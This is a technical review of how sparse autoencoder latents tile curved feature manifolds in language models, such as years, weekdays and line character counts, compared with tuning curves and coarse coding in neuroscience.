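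This would reconcile the experiments with Dorrell's theory, which allows any set of activations. A one-layer encoder with fixed offsets cannot produce the activations that tiling requires when intensity varies. The proof above covers only exact reconstruction by ReLU latents, so for JumpReLU autoencoders the evidence for this explanation is the poor reconstructions in the table.

The explanation also depends on where the manifold lies. Michaud and colleagues centred their hyperspheres on zero. Engels and colleagues instead suggested a cone for the circles they found in GPT-2. On a cone, a point at angle $\theta$ and intensity $r$ is $r\,(h, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where $h$ is the distance of the circle's plane from zero at intensity 1. A ReLU latent with the encoder pattern $g\,(-c, \cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ and no offset then has the activation

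$$\text{ReLU}\big(g\,r\,(\cos(\theta - \varphi) - c\,h)\big).$$

The term $ch$ narrows the arc as an offset would, but it scales with the feature's intensity, so the latent is active on the same arc at every intensity and its activation is proportional to $r$. ReLU autoencoders could therefore tile a cone even though they stopped tiling the centred shells. The result for varying intensity is evidence that tiling isn't inevitable, but it may not hold for the manifolds of language models.

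### Does TopK avoid the problem?

Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK autoencoders, whose latents can have narrow receptive fields without a fixed offset. Doubling the input doubles all the encoder outputs, so the same $k$ latents stay active. Hindupur and colleagues describe a TopK latent's receptive field as a union of pyramids that open outwards from zero, or from an offset that many implementations subtract before encoding. A TopK latent can therefore cover a narrow arc at every intensity, as in the last column of the table.

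TopK autoencoders still gain nothing from tiling when enough latents can be active to span the manifold. Using all $k$ latents carries no penalty, and at $k = 2$ four latents reconstruct every point of a plane exactly, so a fifth would bring no improvement. In an experiment with two-dimensional data, Hindupur and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders with a larger $k$ used only two latents, at right angles, as a basis for all the data. Tiling helps when the number of active latents available for a feature is smaller than the feature's embedding dimension.

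Even then, tiling works only if the dictionary can cover the feature finely enough. Hindupur and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 latents on five Gaussian clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The points fill each cluster's dimensions instead of lying along a thin curve or surface. For each cluster, the TopK autoencoder's error fell below 20% of the variance only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. The six-dimensional cluster required $k = 8$. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders did better because they could activate more latents on clusters with more dimensions.

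In a language model, TopK probably only partly avoids the problem of intensity, because all the features on a token share the same $k$ places. A weekday latent is active only if its output is among the $k$ largest on that token, and this cut-off depends mostly on the other features present. It acts much like a JumpReLU threshold that changes from token to token. A faint weekday may have no active latent and a strong one may have several, so the width of the arcs again depends on intensity.

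Bhalla and colleagues mapped which latent was most active at each point in the space around Llama's weekday circle. The boundaries between TopK latents followed angles, while those between L1 latents were straight cuts, as Hindupur and colleagues would predict. The maps show the shape of the tiles, but not whether TopK uses more latents than the other designs when intensity varies.

### Latents that respond to a location

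Half-spaces and pyramids have no outer limit, so a latent that responds to a faint feature also responds to anything stronger in the same direction. Hindupur and colleagues showed the effect of this with clusters in a plane at different distances from zero. They measured how well a single latent matched a cluster by its F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active on all of the cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on a cluster closer to zero that no straight line could separate.

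To avoid this, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an autoencoder in which each latent has a location in activation space as well as a decoder direction. The encoder measures the distance from the input to each location, then gives the nearest latents positive weights that sum to 1 and sets the rest to zero. The best SpaDE latents scored 1 on both clusters. The design makes tiling more local, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that it can produce overly specialised latents if too few are active at once.

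Their experiments used concepts that never occurred together, whereas language models add many features together. Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE on Llama, where it explained only about 62% of the variance. They also prove that if locations cover the sum of two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces to within $\varepsilon$, and the second manifold stays at least $\delta$ from zero, then every location is at least $\delta - \varepsilon$ from the first manifold. Each location then stands for a combination of values from the two manifolds. If two circles occur together, tiling each at 24 positions this way takes $24 \times 24 = 576$ locations, whereas an autoencoder that adds directions can tile them separately with 48 latents.

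## Which latents respond to ranges of numbers, years and dates?

Years are the clearest example of tiling that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model 199 prompts consisting of "The date is" and a year, and recorded the layer 19 activation on the last token. These activations lie on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. For each autoencoder, they plotted the tuning curves of the top ten latents, which show how each latent's activation changes with the year.

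Most of the autoencoders had two kinds of latents that responded to years. Some followed the decade, and others followed the final digit, so one that was active for 1987 would be active again for 1997 and 2007. The activation curves rose and fell smoothly, and those of neighbouring latents overlapped.

Dividing the years in this way takes fewer latents than giving each year its own. The 199 years span about twenty decades, so twenty decade latents and ten digit latents could identify every year.

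### A tile that recurs every ten years

A final-digit latent responds to scattered years, but these years can be neighbours in activation space. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a structure that would explain this. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they could describe the activation for a whole number $a$ with one coordinate that grows in proportion to $a$ and four pairs of coordinates

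$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

Each pair places the number on a circle, and the position repeats every $T$ numbers. The models also use this structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for a number in an addition problem with the point their formula predicts, and the replacement had about 86% of the real activation's effect on the answer.

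On the circle with $T = 10$, all numbers ending in 7 share one point, and those ending in 6 and 8 lie 36° to either side. A ReLU latent tuned to that point has the activation

$$z(a) = \text{ReLU}\left(g\cos\frac{2\pi(a - 7)}{10} - b\right).$$

If $b/g$ is between 0.81 and 1, the latent is active only on numbers ending in 7. If $b/g$ is between 0.31 and 0.81, it is also active, more weakly, on those ending in 6 and 8. Its receptive field on the circle is a single arc, but its tuning curve plotted against the year is a row of evenly spaced bumps, so a tile need not be one unbroken range of values.

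The decade latents require another bend in the curve. If the decades lay in order along a straight axis, a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, with its single flat boundary, could respond to all years after 1950, but not to the 1950s alone. The circle with $T = 100$ would provide the bend, and each decade would take up 36° of it. A latent tuned only to this circle would respond to the same decade in every century. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their formula to numbers from 0 to 99, which go round the circle once, so their fit does not test whether the pattern repeats.

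*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes a bent curve for the years of the twentieth century at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The order of the years along the curve almost exactly matches the calendar, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Modell and colleagues isolated the curve using a group of autoencoder latents that Engels and colleagues had identified. They also found that an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, arranges the dates from 1 January to 31 December in a loop. Clustering an autoencoder's latents had already recovered circles for months and weekdays in Mistral 7B. These results show that the curves exist, but they do not include tuning curves for individual latents, which would show the range of years or dates each one responds to.

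Final-digit latents may well appear in other models. According to *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care*, different model families develop almost the same periodic representations of numbers. Some latents depend on the final digits of two numbers. A review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a latent that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5.

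### Weekdays, ages, temperatures and colours

For the other variables too, Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation on the last token of the prompt, which is sometimes the value itself and sometimes a later word.

| Variable | Prompts | Template | Where the activation is recorded | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 199 | "The date is {year}" | end of the year | helix |
| Weekday | 420 | "It's {time} on {day}" | name of the day | circle |
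| Age | 99 | "They are {age} years old." | after the age | line |
| Temperature | 150 | "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" | after the temperature | line |
| Colour | about 900 | "The hex code {code} is for the color" | after the code | bowl |

For weekdays, their map of the most active latent at each point around the circle has regions that correspond to different days. But the map would have regions even if the latents only detected the names of the days, because some latent is always the most active. The prompts include 60 times for each day, so a stricter check would be whether the Tuesday latent becomes active late on Monday.

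The tuning curves for colours are less orderly than those for years. Bhalla and colleagues describe the colour latents as having mixed selectivity across hue, meaning that they do not each cover one clean range of the colour wheel. They also found mixed selectivity for sentence length. For temperature, the evidence for local latents is the cold-weather and extreme-heat latents already mentioned. For age, they report the curve but no tuning curves.

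The curves affect what Llama writes. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the activation for a temperature along its curve in small steps, the probabilities of next words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly.

### Ranges of years in GPT-2

One latent in GPT-2 small responds to a short, unbroken range of years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports this latent in a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents, each of which contributes to the output of its own layer and every later layer. The researchers used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a later year, and varied the last two digits of the starting year. The latent contributed to the prediction only when those digits were between 06 and 14. Within that range it promoted completions from about 10 to 30 and suppressed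 higher ones.

The researchers selected this latent because it was influential on the prompt with 1711, so it is no surprise that its range includes 11. They hypothesise that many similar latents exist, but showing that these tile the century would require repeating the selection with other starting years. They also found latents with no such range. One promotes high years almost regardless of the starting year, and others represent parity, or whether a number is even or odd. A parity latent is an extreme case of a scattered tile, and it matches the period of 2 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula.

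*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) found a coarser division in an earlier experiment with a much smaller dictionary. It trained an autoencoder with 100 latents on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads, using similar prompts about wars. The latents' joint activations separated low years from high ones, with gradual transitions in some heads. Individual latents did not each come to represent one two-digit year, which was the possibility the experiment set out to test.

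### Orders of magnitude and public labels

A search for latents tuned to the size of a number gave a much less orderly result. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) used autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. They grouped numbers from 5,000 samples of web text into nine orders of magnitude, from single digits to hundreds of millions. At four layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they examined the 20 latents whose average activation varied most between these groups.

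Bassi and Tomar called a latent selective if its highest activation was more than three times its average. At layer 2 of the 2B model, 12 of the 20 latents were selective, and at layer 4 of the 9B model, 10 were. With nine groups, a latent equally active on three and silent on the rest just fails this test, so the selective latents respond mainly to very few magnitudes. But those magnitudes need not be neighbours, and Bassi and Tomar describe the tuning curves as erratic.

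They also stress that none of the latents increased or decreased steadily with magnitude. This is weak evidence against tiling, since a tile in the middle of a curve should respond most to middle values. The erratic shapes of the tuning curves are stronger evidence, but they may partly reflect that Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time. Its activations on the first digit of 4210 can't depend on the three digits that follow. If the averages include such tokens, the tuning curves could be erratic regardless of how the model represents magnitude.

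Automatic labels are not much help in finding ranges. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents from Gemma Scope and other public dictionaries, labels a latent at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B "four-digit years". For a latent at layer 12 of the same model, the label on Neuronpedia is "references to years and data related to historical events". A latent in the 27B model has the label "years and numbers after words" on Neuronpedia. None of these labels names a decade, a century or a historical period, but a latent that responded only to the 1980s could also receive the label "four-digit years". Finding its range would require a tuning curve. (Gemma Scope also has near-duplicate latents for digits, which matter for the scaling of autoencoders.)

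### Tiles or token detectors?

A latent that looks like a tile may only be detecting a particular token. For example, seven latents that each detected the name of one day would look like a perfect tiling of the weekday circle. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) tried to predict which input tokens would activate each latent, and found that only 24% of the latents did not respond to any single token.

The problem is especially serious for years in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Llama 3.1 8B has single tokens for the numbers from 0 to 999, so a four-digit year takes at least two tokens. The tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, which turns 1987 into "198" and "7". Years in the same decade therefore share their first token, and years with the same final digit share their last token. The final-digit latents that Bhalla and colleagues found could be detecting a token such as "7", and their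 decade latents could be detecting that the previous token was, for example, "198".

A first way to tell tiles from token detectors is by the shape of their tuning curves. A latent that depends only on the first token should be equally active throughout a decade and change abruptly at its ends, for example between 1989 and 1990, whereas a tile should peak at some year and fade on both sides, wherever the tokens change. On the circle of final digits, a tile may respond weakly to 6 and 8 as well as 7, while a pure token detector would respond only to 7. Bhalla and colleagues describe the curves as smooth, which favours tiling, but they did not compare the edges with the token boundaries.

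A more decisive test would change the tokens but keep the value the same, for example by writing 1987 in words, in Roman numerals or as "the year after 1986". A latent that represents the year should stay active, while a detector for "7" should not. This test only works if the model itself places these forms near 1987 on its curve. Otherwise, a latent that covers that part of the curve would also be inactive. Final digits are simpler to test in Llama, where 47, 187 and 207 are each a different single token. A latent active on all three, but not on 46 or 188, cannot be detecting one token.

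Some evidence suggests that these latents respond to more than individual tokens. "06" to "14" are separate tokens in GPT-2, yet the latent that Goodfire found responds across that range. It is most active just before a larger number appears, rather than on the starting year. Another of Goodfire's latents, which responds to later years, was active on a date in Roman numerals, although this is only one example. In Bhalla and colleagues' prompts about ages, temperatures and colours, the last token is the same whatever the value, so a latent whose activation on that token varies with the value must depend on information from earlier in the prompt. That information could still be the identity of an earlier token. Colours are the hardest to explain this way, because hue depends on the whole hex code.

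Yet the tuning curves for hue are less clean than those for years, where tokens offer an easy explanation. Bassi and Tomar draw a similar contrast between magnitude and bracket depth, the number of brackets open at a given point in a text. They found orderly latents for bracket depth, and think this is because the model can work out the depth from the current token. But a closing bracket can occur at any depth, and a classifier trained to read the depth from Gemma's activations was right at least 99% of the time on its training data and only about 53% of the time on new data. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the classifier had learned shortcuts based on particular tokens. A control used by Kantamneni and Tegmark could help to rule out such shortcuts. When they fitted their formula to numbers in a random order, the fitted points no longer affected the model's answers. A similar control for latents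 would check whether neighbouring values share more latents than randomly chosen pairs do. They should if the latents are tiles with overlapping receptive fields, but not if each token has its own detector.

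## How do latents divide up token position and character count?

Position on a line is a cleaner test of tiling than years or weekdays because the same word can occur anywhere on a line, so a latent that responds to a word's position can't simply be detecting that word. The most detailed evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width.

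Haiku's only input is a sequence of tokens. To predict a line break, it has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. In one test prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the next word, "aluminum", would exceed that limit. Haiku correctly predicts a newline instead.

### Ten latents for 150 counts

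Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries so that no line exceeded a chosen width. They used 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. A token's character count is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token itself.

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million latents to analyse Haiku's activations. Two latents that were active at the end of the aluminum prompt seemed to respond to character counts, one from 35 to 55 and the other from 45 to 65. To find others, they averaged each latent's activation at each count and looked for latents whose average varied smoothly and strongly with the count. They found ten in the first layers of the model.

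The ranges of neighbouring latents overlap, so two or three are active at most counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. If two or three of the ten latents are active at every count from 1 to 150, their ranges must average 30 to 45 characters, compared with about 20 for the two latents from the aluminum prompt.

These ten latents are enough to rebuild the curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations of all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. These vectors trace the six-dimensional curve described earlier and resemble a helix in the first three dimensions. The researchers then reconstructed each activation from the ten latents alone and averaged the results the same way. The rebuilt curve stayed close to the original, with small kinks near the latents' decoder directions.

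Tiling would produce such kinks. Between two neighbouring decoder directions, the reconstruction is mostly a mixture of the same two latents, so it stays close to the plane they span. Past a decoder direction, one latent fades out and another replaces it, so the curve turns towards a new plane.

The close match is between averages, and the ten latents may reconstruct individual tokens less well. Even the classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to predict the character count from Haiku's activations were typically off by five characters.

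Tiling represents character count with few active latents. To span all six dimensions with a positive and a negative latent for each axis, the crosscoder would need twelve latents, with about six active at a time. With tiling, it uses ten latents, and only two or three are active at a time, because they cover just the curve and not the whole space around it. Nearly every token in wrapped text has a character count, so this reduction applies very often.

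Haiku has similar families of latents for related quantities. Some latents are active on newline tokens and respond to the width of the line that just ended, and others respond to the number of characters remaining. A coarser family in layer 0 responds to the length of the current token, with overlapping latents for short, medium and long words. Some common tokens activate none of these length latents. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the latents specific to those tokens also carry information about their length.

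### A linear fit to a curve

A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. After layer 1 of Haiku, such a probe accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the character count ($R^2 = 0.985$). This fit alone does not show that the count lies along a straight line in activation space.

But a linear probe measures position along a single direction and ignores how the activations vary in all others. On a helix, the height alone would give the count exactly, however often the curve wound around its axis. A curve without a straight axis can also score highly. Suppose that equally frequent counts lie at equal spacing along half a circle, at angles $\theta$ from $-90°$ to $90°$. The best linear probe then uses $\sin\theta$, and

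$$R^2 = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta\sin\theta]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)\,\operatorname{Var}(\sin\theta)} = \frac{(2/\pi)^2}{(\pi^2/12)\,(1/2)} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986.$$

A half circle therefore gives almost the same score as Haiku's activations. For counts spread around a full circle, the same calculation gives $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61, even though every count still has its own exact position. A probe's $R^2$ depends on the shape of the curve as well as on how precisely the model stores the count.

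The similarities between the vectors for different counts are better evidence of the shape. On a straight line, the cosine similarity to any point can only fall with distance. In Haiku, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as the difference between them grows, then becomes positive again, a pattern Gurnee and colleagues call ringing.

They attribute the oscillation in similarity to the same shortage of space that makes the curve twist. They took an arrangement in which nearby counts are similar and distant ones perpendicular, and compressed it into five dimensions, which made the similarities oscillate. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same pattern. The simulation shows that crowding can produce ripples, but not that Haiku's training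 worked this way.

### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether Haiku uses this curve. In the first, they zeroed out the character-count subspace of the activations at one early layer, and removed random subspaces of the same size as a baseline. Removing the character-count subspace had a large effect on Haiku's predictions only when the correct next token was a newline.

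In the second experiment, they changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt from 42 to another value by subtracting the average activation for 42 and adding the average for the new count. They did this at three early layers, on the last two tokens. This changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, even when they made the change only within the six dimensions.

A subspace can also carry unrelated features in superposition, and removing it would damage those too. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less of a concern here, because the count is present on so many tokens that sharing its dimensions would cause a lot of interference. The fact that mainly newline predictions suffered supports them. But both experiments act on the subspace as a whole and would give the same results however the crosscoder had divided it. They are evidence that Haiku uses the curve, and they don't show that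 the ten tiles are units of its computation. (Later attention heads compare the count with the line width.)

### Token positions in GPT-2

Latents also tile a token's position in the whole text, counted in tokens. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) studies this in GPT-2 small, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer. Because these sums are known exactly, Chughtai and Lau could give the autoencoder every combination of token and position instead of a sample of text.

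The autoencoder had 24,576 latents, and its training texts were 128 tokens long. Chughtai and Lau averaged each latent's activation over all possible tokens at each position, then scored the latent by its highest average. Only about 50 latents stood out. Their activations hardly changed with the token, so they aren't token detectors. Most of them cover a range of positions, but each of the first few positions has one or more latents of its own. GPT-2's position vectors are also farther apart at the start of a text, so the autoencoder has more latents where the curve formed by these vectors is longer.

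Before the ReLU, the encoder output of each of these latents rises and falls along the text almost like a sine wave. Only one peak is above zero, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. A latent can therefore be active over a single short range even on a curve that repeatedly bends back towards the latent's direction.

Chughtai and Lau attribute the small number of latents to how similar neighbouring positions are, and suggest that the sparsity penalty discourages latents with similar directions. But the penalty depends only on activations, not on how similar the directions are. Diminishing returns are a more likely explanation, since finer tiles on the circle always lowered the loss, but soon by very little. Chughtai and Lau expect the number of position latents to grow predictably with dictionary width, though they tested only one dictionary.

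The tiling fails beyond position 128, where the training texts ended. Latents for early positions become active again much later in the text. Latents for words also fail, and one that should respond to arrows such as "->" became active on the token "leep". The reconstruction error was larger than that of a random vector of similar length. These failures are consistent with ReLU latents having half-space receptive fields, which have no outer limit. Training stops a latent from responding to the wrong part of the curve only where there is training data, so the curve can re-enter the latent's receptive field later. Chughtai and Lau note that autoencoders for Pythia, a family of models that encodes position differently, don't seem to have this problem.

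### The character count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats much of the Haiku study on open-weight models. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and examined public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2.

In Llama and Gemma, many of the latents that vary most with the count have hill-shaped tuning curves. One Llama latent peaks at a count of about 62, and one Gemma latent at about 69. The peaks of the top 20 latents cover almost the whole line in each model. GPT-2's tuning curves are less clean and are concentrated near the ends of the line. GPT-2 also predicts line breaks poorly. Its four sizes got between 12% and 20% right, compared with 78% for Gemma 2 9B.

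The T-Tech team also measured how well a linear probe predicts the count at each layer and how much of the variation among the average activations lies in three dimensions.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | $R^2$ at that layer | Variation in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
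| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Compared with the results for Haiku, the probes are less accurate and work best in later layers, and the curves lie mostly in three dimensions instead of six.

The lower $R^2$ doesn't necessarily mean that these models count less precisely. In the two main dimensions, Llama's curve turns by an average of 1.94° per character, or about 290° over a whole line. It is harder for a linear probe to read the character count from a curve that bends this far than from a half circle. The probe's $R^2$ for Gemma 3 4B was only 0.49, even though the Gemma 3 models predicted 64% to 75% of line breaks correctly.

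Using a single line width may explain why the best layers come later. If every line has about 150 characters, the characters so far and the characters remaining add up to about 150, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Haiku has latents for the characters remaining about a third of the way through the model, well after the count itself appears. The later layers in the open models could therefore partly reflect the characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width, so they could separate the two quantities.

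T-Tech's team also fitted a repeating cycle to the curves and found a period of about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, close to the line width. They tested only one width, so it is unclear whether the period would change with line length.

Their test of whether the latents account for the curve was easier to pass than the one for Haiku. They projected the average activations onto the subspace spanned by the selected latents' directions, and the projected curve nearly matched the original in Llama and Gemma. This shows that the directions cover the right subspace, but not that the latents activate at the right counts and with the right strengths to rebuild the curve, which Gurnee and colleagues did test.

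### Brackets, indentation and tables

Besides magnitude and bracket depth, Bassi and Tomar looked for tiling in other ordered variables: how far a line of Python code is indented, and which row and column of a table a token is in. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. Qwen3 4B had no public autoencoder, so they could examine the shape of its representations but not whether latents tile them.

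The table shows how many dimensions hold 90% of the variation among the average activations for each value. It also shows how many of the 20 latents that vary most are selective, meaning that their peak is more than three times their average, at whichever layer has the most selective latents.

| Variable | Values | Dimensions | Selective latents, Gemma 2 2B | Selective latents, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
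| Open brackets | 11 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Table column | 9 | 1 | not reported | not reported |
| Indentation | 6 | 2–3 | 7 | 8 |
| Table row | 15 | 1–4 | 8 | 10 |
| Magnitude | 9 | 4–5 | 12 | 10 |

Bassi and Tomar find weak tiling for indentation and table rows, where the latents are less orderly than those for bracket depth but more orderly than those for magnitude. These latents mostly pick out the value zero, meaning no indentation or the first row. Bassi and Tomar also claim tiling for table columns but give no figures for the latents.

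The counts of selective latents don't reflect these differences well. Magnitude has more selective latents than indentation, although its tuning curves are erratic. The test is also easier to pass for variables with more values. For example, a latent that is equally active at two of the six indentation levels and inactive at the others fails, while one that is equally active in four of the fifteen table rows passes.

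The evidence for brackets is weaker than it looks. In Gemma 2 2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only depth 0 clearly differs. One dimension may be enough mainly because it separates text outside brackets from text inside them. Of the three tuning curves that Bassi and Tomar show, one belongs to a detector for depth 0, one rises steadily and one peaks at the greatest depth, so none peaks in the middle of the range. The depth-0 latent is also among the top 20 for at least one other variable, and Bassi and Tomar describe such latents as markers for the beginning of a structure.

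Bassi and Tomar explain the bracket result by saying that the model can work out the value from the current token, and they extend this explanation to clean one-dimensional manifolds in general. They present the bracket and column results as a replication of Haiku's curve, but that curve needs six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation, while the bracket averages need one for 90%. The character count also depends on every token since the last line break, yet its tiling is the most orderly of these examples. The explanation may predict a manifold's shape, but it doesn't predict which variables latents will tile.

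To check where each model stores the information, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's activation in the three main dimensions with the activation of a token that had a different value. For brackets, indentation and tables, the accuracy of their probes fell by between 26 and 83 percentage points. Replacing three random dimensions lowered it by at most one point. Unlike the patching in Haiku, this test measures the effect on a probe, not on the model's output.

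Table rows may be more orderly in Haiku. In 20 synthetic tables, Gurnee and colleagues found some latents for particular rows and others for particular columns. In larger tables, both row and column numbers lay on curves shaped like the seam of a baseball, with the same ringing as the character count. The difference could come from the models or from the dictionaries, since Bassi and Tomar's were hundreds of times smaller. Gemma 2 9B can support hill-shaped latents, because the T-Tech team found them for the character count in a dictionary with more than 120,000 latents. Using that dictionary on indentation and table rows would show whether their weak tiling comes from too few latents.

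## What do tuning curves and coarse coding explain about these latents?

Neuroscientists have studied overlapping, hill-shaped responses for decades. A tuning curve plots a neuron's average firing rate against some property of a stimulus. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) gives as examples visual cortex neurons that prefer edges at one angle, place cells, and cricket neurons that sense wind direction.

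A broadly tuned neuron responds to many values of a variable, but its firing rate changes too slowly to distinguish neighbouring values well, whereas a narrowly tuned neuron distinguishes a few values well and gives no information about the rest. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* explains that sensory systems often handle this trade-off through population coding, which uses many neurons with different tuning curves for the same variable.

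Gurnee and colleagues compare Haiku's character-count latents to place cells along a track, and Bhalla and colleagues compare Llama's year latents to population codes. These comparisons help explain how latents that each respond to a wide range of values can together represent a value precisely, but they are much weaker evidence about how the language model itself works.

### Reading a value from two latents

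*Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction* (Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner, 1986) describes a similar puzzle in the motor cortex of primates. Each neuron was only broadly tuned to the direction of an arm movement, yet the animals moved their arms precisely. *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) describes a code, based on recordings from 475 neurons, that could explain this precision. Each neuron contributes a vector in its preferred direction, with a length proportional to the change in its firing rate. The sum of these vectors points in the direction of the movement well before the movement begins.

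A sparse autoencoder's decoder computes the same kind of sum. Suppose two neighbouring latents on a circle have decoder directions at 0° and 45° and activations of 0.707 and 0.366. Their contributions add up to

$$0.707\,(1,\,0) + 0.366\,(0.707,\,0.707) = (0.966,\,0.259) = (\cos 15^\circ,\,\sin 15^\circ),$$

so the two latents locate the point at 15°, where neither of them points.

Neither activation alone would show that the point is at 15°. If the circle has a latent every 45°, the latent at 0° also has activation 0.707 when the point is at −15°, or when the point is at 0° and the feature is at 0.707 of its full intensity. The ratio of the two activations removes this ambiguity. Doubling the feature's intensity doubles both activations, so the sum is twice as long but still points to 15°.

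The decoder's task is harder because its sum must have the right length as well as the right direction. The vectors of many overlapping neurons can add up to one that points the right way but is far too long. In an autoencoder, that extra length would be a large reconstruction error.

### Width and accuracy

The precision of such a code depends on the number of units and the width of their receptive fields. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) worked this out in *Distributed Representations* for units that are either on or off. Each unit is on when a point lies within a distance $r$ of the unit's centre, and the $n$ centres are scattered at random through a $k$-dimensional space. The accuracy of the code is the number of times the set of active units changes as the point moves a standard distance.

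The set changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a field. In a plane, a straight path crosses every field whose centre lies within $r$ of it, so the number of crossings is proportional to both $n$ and $r$. In $k$ dimensions, those centres fill a cylinder of radius $r$ around the path, and its cross-section grows as $r^{k-1}$. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} \propto n\,r^{k-1}.$$

Hinton and colleagues call the use of wide, overlapping receptive fields coarse coding. In six dimensions, doubling the radius of the fields makes the code 32 times as accurate with the same number of units.

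On a curve, $k = 1$, so the formula does not depend on the width. Each latent's range has two ends, so $n$ latents divide a circle into at most $2n$ distinguishable arcs, however wide their ranges. Ranges that meet end to end without overlapping give $n$ arcs, so overlap can at most double the accuracy. The large gains of coarse coding therefore apply only to features of higher intrinsic dimension, such as colour.

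Latents also vary in how strongly they are active, and this changes the effect of tuning width. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, showed that for noisy neurons the effect depends on the dimension $k$ of the variable. Roughly, if every tuning curve becomes $w$ times as wide, $w^k$ times as many units are active at each point, but each unit's activation changes only $1/w$ times as fast. If the noise is independent and of fixed size, each unit's information about a small change in the variable is proportional to the square of that slope, so the total information changes by a factor of $w^{k-2}$. Under these assumptions, narrower tuning increases the information on a curve, leaves it unchanged on a surface and reduces it in three or more dimensions.

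Narrow tuning also requires enough units to cover the variable's whole range. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* found that a neuron's tuning sharpness strongly affected its contribution to a large group but had little effect in a small one.

Pouget and colleagues (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, argue that whether narrow or wide tuning is better depends on how the noise is correlated between neurons. An autoencoder adds no noise of its own, but other features in the same activation vector interfere with its latents. Neighbouring latents on a circle respond to similar patterns, so the same interference tends to raise both activations or lower both. In the example above, raising both activations by 0.05 moves the decoded angle by only about 0.6°, while raising one and lowering the other moves it by about 2.2°.

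Latents on a curve have wide ranges mainly because the autoencoder has assigned only a few latents to the curve, and those few must cover it without gaps. Coarse coding doesn't explain the wide ranges. Hinton and colleagues attribute its efficiency to units being active more often, whereas a sparsity penalty favors units that are rarely active. An on-off unit conveys at most one bit, which it does when active half the time, while a unit active on 1% of tokens conveys only 0.08 bits on average.

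Hinton and colleagues also point out that coarse coding fails when several nearby values are present at once. Suppose a feature on the circle takes the values 0° and 30° on the same token. The two vectors add up to one vector at 15° with an intensity of 1.93, and the two latents have activations of 1.37 and 0.71, the same as for a single feature of that intensity at 15°. A different dictionary could not separate the two values, because the network's activation is ambiguous. Character counts avoid this problem because each token has only one count.

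### The range on a label

Given these calculations, we should read a label such as "fires on 35 to 55", which would suit one of Haiku's character-count latents, as the range of a single latent. The dictionary as a whole may still place a token more precisely than to within 20 characters.

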